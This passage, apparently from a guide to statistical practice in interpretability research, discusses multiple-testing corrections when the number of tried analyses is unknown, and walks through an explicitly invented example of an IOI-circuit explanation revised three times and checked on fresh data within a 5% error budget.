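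### When nobody wrote down the candidates

The Bonferroni and false-discovery procedures both require the number of claims tested. If the ten edges above were the best of 200 tested, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the first edge would be 0.00025, and none of the ten would pass. A reader who saw only the ten p-values couldn't know this.

Often there is no definite number of tests to correct for. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) notes that researchers who try several analyses before settling on one usually have no clearly defined family of tests. The count would also have to include analyses that the researcher could have run but didn't.

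The other methods have similar requirements. A confidence sequence remains valid if the researcher stops early, but not if they switch the metric partway through. A bound over every subset of edges holds for any choice of edges, but not if the researcher also changes the ablation or the inputs.

*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that unreported tests can bias a researcher's theoretical conclusions but don't change the error rate of the reported test. That doesn't help a reader who sees only one circuit because it did best out of many. Testing that circuit on fresh data solves the problem, even when the record of earlier tests is lost, because the new test covers only one claim.

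### One claim revised twice

The following record is invented. A researcher wants to show that an explanation of the IOI circuit predicts the model's answer in more than 80% of interchange tests. The researcher runs 400 new tests with different wordings on each version of the explanation, so the results are independent. The total error budget is 5%, divided as above.

| Version | Claim | Score on the data that suggested it | Fresh test | Level required | Result |
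| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The heads pass on the repeated name itself | 85% | 296 of 400 (74%) | 2.5% | Not confirmed |
| 2 | The heads pass on the position of the repeated name | 88% | 332 of 400 (83%) | 0.83% | Not confirmed (p ≈ 0.07) |
| 3 | Version 2, only for prompts with exactly two names | 87% | 348 of 400 (87%) | 0.42% | Confirmed (p < 0.001) |

Version 2 came from studying the failures in the first test, and its score of 88% is from rescoring those same 400 cases. In the second test, it was right in 314 of the 360 cases without a third name but in only 18 of the 40 with one, which suggested version 3.

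The researcher may report version 3 as confirmed, with a score of 87% and a lower bound of about 82%. The main statement of the claim should include the limit to two names, because version 2 lacked that limit and didn't pass. Versions 1 and 2 should stay in the report as unconfirmed. The second test didn't refute version 2, whose true score could still be above 80%.

Two other findings are only exploratory. The explanation seems to fail on prompts with three names, but the researcher singled out those 40 cases after seeing the results. The idea that position explains the model better than the name does is also untested, because the researcher scored both versions only on the data that suggested the change. The researcher could have tested it by planning to score version 1 on the third set too.

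The three tests used 3.75 of the 5 percentage points in the error budget. If someone later finds a two-name template on which version 3 fails, the researcher can still test a fourth version at the 0.25% level.
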